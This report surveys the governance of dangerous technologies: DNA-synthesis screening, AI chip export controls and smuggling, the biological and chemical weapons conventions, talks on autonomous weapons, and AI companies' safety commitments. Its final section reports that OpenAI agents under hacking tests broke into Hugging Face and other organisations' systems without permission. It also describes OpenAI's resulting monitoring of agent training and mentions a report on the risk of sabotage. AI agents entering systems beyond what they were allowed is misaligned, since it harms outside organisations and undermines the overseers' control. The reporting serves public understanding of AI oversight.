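Britain published guidance in October 2024 for both sellers and buyers of synthetic DNA. Sellers should, for example, ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, although the government has since made compulsory screening a priority. IFP cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimated that compulsory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. The costs are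 fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on two unknowns: how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one.

The European Union is closer to a binding law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require all companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. National authorities would audit them and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. New Zealand included a screening requirement in a gene technology bill, but the bill has stalled in a dispute over its rules on genetically modified organisms.

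If the EU act and a comprehensive American law both passed, they would cover the 36% of gene-length DNA providers based in those markets, and any foreign company selling there. To reach the 80% target, most Chinese sellers would also have to screen.

### Export controls on AI chips

The supply of advanced AI chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export the most powerful chips, and equipment for making them, to China. It wanted to slow China's progress in military and other advanced AI.

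A chip seller knows much less than a DNA seller about what a customer plans to do. The same chip can run software for reading hospital images or for designing a weapon, and the order doesn't show which. Export officials therefore have to judge a sale by the chip's power and the buyer's identity. Chips also last for years and are easy to resell, so a chip sold to an honest buyer may later reach someone who misuses it.

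The first rules covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia got around them by making versions for China with slower connections, which were legal until the US government tightened the rules a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a leading model on about 2,000 of these slower chips.

The controls have clearly affected sales. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41%. Part of the shift came from the Chinese government urging companies to buy local chips. The figures could support arguments for or against the controls, because Chinese laboratories had less access to the best American chips, but their domestic suppliers gained customers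 and money to improve.

Smuggling has weakened the controls. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which prosecutors say smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to send chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars to China. These cases include only smugglers who were caught, and SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, puts the total far higher. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to a news summary (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). An H100, one of the restricted chips, needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so this would be roughly a million H100s, or fewer of the newer models, which use more power.

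Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that the hearing did not establish how many chips had reached China or how they got there. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so it may not know who ends up with them.

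In late 2026 the American government was loosening some controls and tightening others. A year earlier, President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, to approved Chinese customers. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved one buyer whose Beijing office looked empty and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. If that is right, the department's customer check failed in a way that a careful DNA seller would want to avoid.

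Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could also legally avoid the controls by renting time on chips in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department began to treat remote access to large numbers of restricted chips as an export that needs a licence. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get licences for their existing Chinese customers or cut them off. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

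Renting out AI chips may be easier to police than selling them. A cloud company that discovers a false identity can close the account the same day, whereas Nvidia cannot recover a chip already in a Chinese data centre. But the rule reaches foreign cloud companies mainly because they need more American chips, and that leverage will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

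## Have treaties restrained biological and autonomous weapons?

A government that wants a dangerous technology for its own armed forces can avoid most checks on sellers by making the technology itself. Other governments have tried to prevent this by treaty. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. Inspectors for the 1993 ban on chemical weapons had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023, but a few members have used chemical weapons anyway. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after 12 years of talks, governments agreed only to spend two more years drafting a text.

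### How the Biological Weapons Convention works

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and had 190 member countries by the end of 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its members promise never to make or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, but the convention does not list which germs are forbidden. Members also promise not to make equipment for using germs or toxins as weapons.

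The same substance can therefore be legal or illegal. A vial of Botox contains a few billionths of a gram of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known. A drug company can make the toxin legally, but a country with several kilograms of it could not plausibly claim it was medicine.

Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers germs that nobody had imagined in 1972. But purposes are hard to check, since a factory can use the same tank to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and governments gave nobody the job of checking. The convention has a support office in Geneva with about four staff. Members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not, and nobody verifies the reports.

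A country that suspects a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The only complaint so far came from Russia, which in 2022 accused the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that held the convention's official documents. Around the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug company that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

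In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been on one day in April 1979 and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

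Foreign governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw enormous production tanks and a chamber for testing explosions, and left convinced that the programme was offensive. So inspectors can recognise some biological weapons work, at least if it is large and someone tells them where to look, but a small laboratory would be much harder to find.

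After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq similarly discovered that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Unable to explain the difference, Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons.

### The 2001 protocol and the current talks

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention an inspection agency. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted routine visits, and allowed investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but would expose commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits.

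The first part of the American argument was reasonable, because a country could hide a weapons laboratory by not declaring it. But if a tip leads inspectors to something a government didn't declare, the government still has to explain it, as Iraq had to. The draft protocol would have let other countries demand that explanation without a war or a Security Council vote.

Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the session ended on 21 August with 93.5% of a draft report provisionally agreed. The talks were further from success than that figure suggests, because countries can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails. The remaining 6.5% also included some of the oldest disputes, such as whether countries may refuse to export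 biological equipment to one another. The United States questioned language about "legally-binding" verification at that session, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions.

Even if countries fully agreed on the draft, it would not create an inspectorate. It would set up an advisory body on science, a system for helping countries with peaceful biology, and another working group to discuss verification. SIPRI reports that the United States has separately encouraged countries to join an initiative that would use AI to monitor compliance. AI might detect unusual purchases or publications, but people would still have to visit the laboratories involved.

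The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will follow in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding".

Despite these failures, CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Hardly any government now defends having them, unlike in the 1960s. But the weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, so many armies might have avoided them even without a treaty. The US government still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes.

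### Declarations and inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bans purposes rather than substances. But it adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with limits that inspectors can check. The first schedule contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks. The third schedule contains chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals a year must declare its production, and inspectors may visit if production exceeds 200 tonnes.

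The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €80 million. In a normal year it inspects more than 200 industrial sites. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The OPCW's governing council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, which is much harder than blocking action in the Security Council, where a single veto is enough. Apparently no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because it would be embarrassing to accuse another country and find nothing.

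The chemical industry helped design this system. Companies hosted trial inspections during the negotiations, and American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. The manufacturers had a commercial reason, because members had to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join.

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. This is the clearest success of any treaty discussed here, though the convention was not the only cause. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, before the convention existed.

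Inspection did not stop every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, including in a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, far more than his government had declared.

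Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2017. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with the nerve agent Novichok. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The Dutch defence ministry reported in July 2025 that Russia was increasing its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025).

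Novichok was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists in 2018, but using it to poison someone was still illegal because the ban depends on what a chemical is used for. Members added this family of chemicals to the first list, Schedule 1, the next year. The case shows why a treaty needs both specific lists, so that companies and inspectors know what to count, and a broad ban, to cover chemicals the lists miss.

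### What could carry over to GNR technologies

Chemical inspections rely partly on quantity, because an army that wants to fight with poison gas needs tonnes of it, and the factories and storage are hard to hide. Germs multiply, so measuring a stock of them means little. A single bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it divides every 30 minutes and has enough food, after 20 hours it will have become 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, bacteria, weighing roughly one gram. A limit of 100 grams, which works for a nerve agent, would be useless for germs that can be regrown from a tiny sample.

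| | Chemical weapons | Engineered germs | Nanotechnology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors measure a dangerous amount? | Yes, usually tonnes | No | For ordinary particles, but not for self-copying machines | They can count chips, but not copies of a program |
| Has industry accepted outside checks? | Yes, and it helped design them | Drug companies resisted; many DNA sellers want compulsory screening | Few companies volunteered even basic reports | No leading company yet has international inspectors |
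| Is there a funded international agency? | OPCW | No, only a small support office | No | No |

Governments could create a funded agency for any of these fields if they wanted one, and companies can change their positions. The problem of quantity is harder to solve, but inspectors can sometimes measure something else. In biology, they can check purchases of nutrients or orders for synthetic DNA. In nanotechnology, Altmann's proposed size limit for small robots would let them measure size. For AI, the most obvious thing to track is the chips that the United States already tries to control.

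### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

Governments usually describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone switches it on. American warships have carried one such weapon, the Phalanx gun, since about 1980. It can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. Few people object to the Phalanx, which fires at missiles over open water, but a drone that searches a town for people to kill is a very different case.

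In 2014 governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted it in 1995, before any army was known to have used such a laser in battle, and none is known to have done so since. The ban was easy to define, and armies gave up little because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

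In 2019 the members adopted 11 guiding principles. One confirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Another was that people must remain responsible for using them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles have no legal force and mostly repeat what governments already accepted, so armies had little reason to change what they did.

### The draft text

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the "rolling text" that an expert group began discussing in 2024. Support had grown for rules in two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those unable to tell soldiers from civilians. The second would limit the rest, for example by restricting where and how long they could operate. Governments could not agree on which weapons belonged in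 each tier.

Countries also argued about individual words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the rules to cover only "lethal" weapons. Most other countries objected that this might leave out weapons that injured people or destroyed buildings. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon "identify" its targets as well as select them, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Others thought this would make the rules too narrow.

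Most governments accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". But Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the laws of war already require such control, which would make it illegal today for an army to use a weapon without it. The United States considered it only good practice.

These arguments stem from a disagreement over whether the world needs a new law. Supporters of a treaty argue that the people who wrote the laws of war assumed a human would decide whom to attack. If a drone kills the wrong person, it may be unclear whether to blame the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. The United States and Russia reply that existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. Both sides have a point, but a general rule against indiscriminate attacks does not specify how often a targeting program may be wrong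 or how long a commander may let a drone hunt unsupervised.

China has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it described the unacceptable ones as weapons that nobody can switch off and that teach themselves to do more than humans expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict very little.

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, has voted for action three times. These resolutions do not bind anyone.

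| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

Russia voted against all three and China abstained each time. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American change partly to the new administration. Support remained very broad, but it did not include the most important military powers.

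### The November 2026 review conference

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at the review conference in Geneva that November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

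The conference needed consensus, however, so Russia or the United States could block a decision alone.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night in detail. Løvold is not a neutral observer, having worked for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. By Friday afternoon, supporters had settled for negotiating a "framework protocol". Overnight they gave up the promise that the result would be binding. At about 2 a.m. a new draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

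The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss claim is generous, since the 2021 review conference also ended with an agreement to keep talking (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021). The group's task is new, but Russia and the United States can still veto whatever it writes.

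Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, but it still helped end most of the legal trade in mines. The ban was weaker when members felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced they were leaving. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same problem, because a country that expects to be invaded may think it needs them.

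### American rules and recent wars

In the meantime, armies follow their own rules. The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Weapons that defend ships and bases, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from these reviews if a person supervises them.

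The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The department does not routinely publish the results of the reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether one has ever stopped a weapon. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that a Pentagon memo in January 2026 set out a plan to speed up military AI.

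Reports of autonomous weapons in use go back several years. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a connection to their operator, but it did not show that any of them had chosen and killed a person by itself. Fortune (2021) mentioned reports of similar weapons in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia and Israel's fighting with Hamas.

Both sides in Ukraine have used AI to help drones find and attack targets, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*. One reason is that jamming can cut the operator's radio link just before a drone arrives. If the operator has already picked a target on the screen, software can keep the drone on course. Such a drone is not usually described as fully autonomous, because a person chose the target. But if the software can also recognise a tank, an update may be enough to let it choose targets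 without the operator.

It is difficult to say how widely armies have used autonomous weapons, because a video of an attack looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Inspectors would need the drone's software and its record of commands, and an army at war is unlikely to hand those over. Swissinfo reported before the November conference that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm a single use. Activists told the Associated Press that drones had chosen their own targets in a few instances but that such drones were not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

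### Proposals for an international AI agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Guterres welcomed the idea a month later. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty under which countries would limit large training runs and track AI chips.

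The arrangements the UN has created for AI are much weaker. Its 40-member scientific panel will write reports and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance will hold meetings, but neither can inspect anything. Bruun and colleagues point out that both deal only with civilian AI.

The IAEA keeps account of nuclear material. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors measure the material, take samples, and put seals and cameras on stores. They want to notice quickly if 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb. The system has had serious failures. Before 1991 Iraq did secret bomb research at a site that inspectors regularly visited, and the discovery led the agency to seek wider powers. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But inspectors have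 made it much harder to secretly divert material from a declared plant.

AI chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, enough electricity for a small city, so a country would struggle to hide it. Inspectors could count the chips and check that none had moved, but they would also need records of the computing work to know whether the chips were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

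Two technical differences make AI harder to inspect than nuclear material. A stolen model can be copied without limit, unlike stolen plutonium. Better software also reduces the number of chips needed for a given model, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips this year and the number fell by two thirds each year, it would need only about 3,700 after three years, and an agency that watched only the largest data centres would miss it.

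The political difference may matter more. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have agreed not to have nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited inspections of civilian sites that they choose. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI and the most to lose by revealing it.

A better precedent may be the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each sent inspectors to the other's bases and factories, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. They accepted these inspections because each wanted the other's missiles gone. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

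## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

No international agency inspects advanced AI, so the companies building it have worked largely under their own promises. In 2023 and 2024 they promised governments that they would test their models, guard them against theft and hold back any they could not make safe enough. By the end of 2024, the 16 companies that made the first set of promises had published evidence of keeping about half of them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not control a model's risks. OpenAI paused some training in August and September 2026, both times after its AI agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission.

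### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The remaining commitments were to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-made images and sound, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

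The commitments were meant to last until laws covered the same subjects, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised very little about its own products.

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each company would decide which risks were intolerable and how to avoid them, and would publish its rules before the next summit, in February 2025. More companies signed later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

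It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists these policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows that ten of the original 16 companies had published one by March 2025. The six that had not were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

### Scoring the White House commitments

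Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

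The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Publish models' abilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Study harms to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
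| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for the commitment to protect model weights, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets full marks in the detailed scores but zero in the text. With either figure, companies showed less evidence of keeping this promise than any other. That does not prove their security was bad, because disclosing security measures can help attackers, and some of the companies hardly develop their own models.

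The highest score, for labelling images and sound, is also misleading. Many companies got full marks because their models produced neither. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%. The eight companies whose models produced images or sound still averaged 84%, and six of them helped run the industry group that sets a labelling standard.

All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let a government institute test their models for risks, and only they had shown that their red-teaming covered every danger named in the commitments. Those dangers included help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, both of which Joy had feared.

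A newer rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, graded eight companies on their safety practices in general. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it was likely to grade strictly.

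### How one policy works

The policies that companies published before and after Seoul mostly follow an "if-then" pattern: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the company must have certain safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Its rule on biological and chemical weapons, as it stood in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), shows how such a policy works.

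A model meets the threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of causing a catastrophe.

There is no fixed test with a pass mark. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that a model is harmless. But a high score does not prove that a beginner could make a weapon. A laboratory trial should provide better evidence, but the one Anthropic supported had ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

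Faced with this uncertainty, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in May 2025. Separate programs check users' questions and the model's answers, and block dangerous ones. Approved users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters and has tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights.

The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Staff draft a report on the risks, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. After deciding, the two officials inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose its directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

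The same two officials propose any changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Changes don't need approval from anyone outside the company and its trust. Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of danger, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

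### Changing a rule instead of breaking it

Anthropic revised its policy seven times between October 2024 and May 2026, and it keeps a public record of the changes, which many organisations do not. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

Several other changes relaxed a rule at about the time the company was struggling to meet it. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard by dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

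Anthropic's safety policy required a detailed argument that a model was safe once it could fully replace a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company said its newest model had not yet reached that threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it removed the threshold in a new version of the policy.

There was a reasonable case for each of these changes. A three-day delay probably harmed nobody, and rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But a company can avoid a recorded violation by relaxing a rule before breaking it, so a compliance score means little unless the scorer also tracks changes to the rules.

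### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The version of 24 February 2026 also removed the policy's best-known promise, that Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Under that promise, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not build the safeguards in time.

Anthropic now argued that if it stopped alone, the world could become less safe. Its rivals would continue, the least careful of them would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also doubted that any company could achieve the strongest security by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation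 RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic still promises to delay a very powerful model in two cases. If no competitor is close behind, it will hold the model back until the model is safe enough. It will also hold back if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. It has not promised to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation it expects may arise. A pause would protect the public least in that situation, because the careless company would continue, but that is also when the public would most want somebody to stop.

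Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, point out that the old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without similar ones. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. A promise to pause also gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has reached the threshold.

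They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have alarmed governments more than a report that rates the risks as high. Many other companies based their policies on Anthropic's, and they may copy the weaker promise without the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. The footnote is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a rule but a poor one against the charge of misleading people, because Anthropic knew that many of them believed the promise was firm and, as Williams and Freund note, did not correct them.

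### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The most important threshold in Anthropic's new policy is for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it could compress two years of progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024.

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

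Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR's "twice as fast" measures something different from the threshold, despite the similar wording. If AI caused 70% of the extra speed, for example, AI alone would have made progress only 1.7 times as fast. On the other hand, METR compared current progress with a recent period. If progress in that period was already faster than in 2018 to 2024, it is now more than twice as fast as in those earlier years. Two honest experts could disagree, from the same data, about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which makes the threshold a poor trigger for anything as serious as a pause.

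Reaching Anthropic's threshold no longer triggers a halt. Under the company's 2025 policy, a similar threshold would have required security strong enough to resist theft by foreign governments, and a halt if the company could not provide it. The 2026 policy instead requires Anthropic to keep detailed logs of its AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, work on new kinds of security, and publish its findings with an outside review. These measures are useful, but the company can keep training stronger models while it carries them out.

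### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is one of the clearest cases of a written threshold changing what an AI company did. On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had a Critical level of hacking ability, which it describes as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of such a model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules.

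The broader pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

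OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and the July break-in showed that this was not enough. It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with access to tools. If an alarm suggests a serious breach and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. That is a considerable amount for a company so short of computing power that by September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

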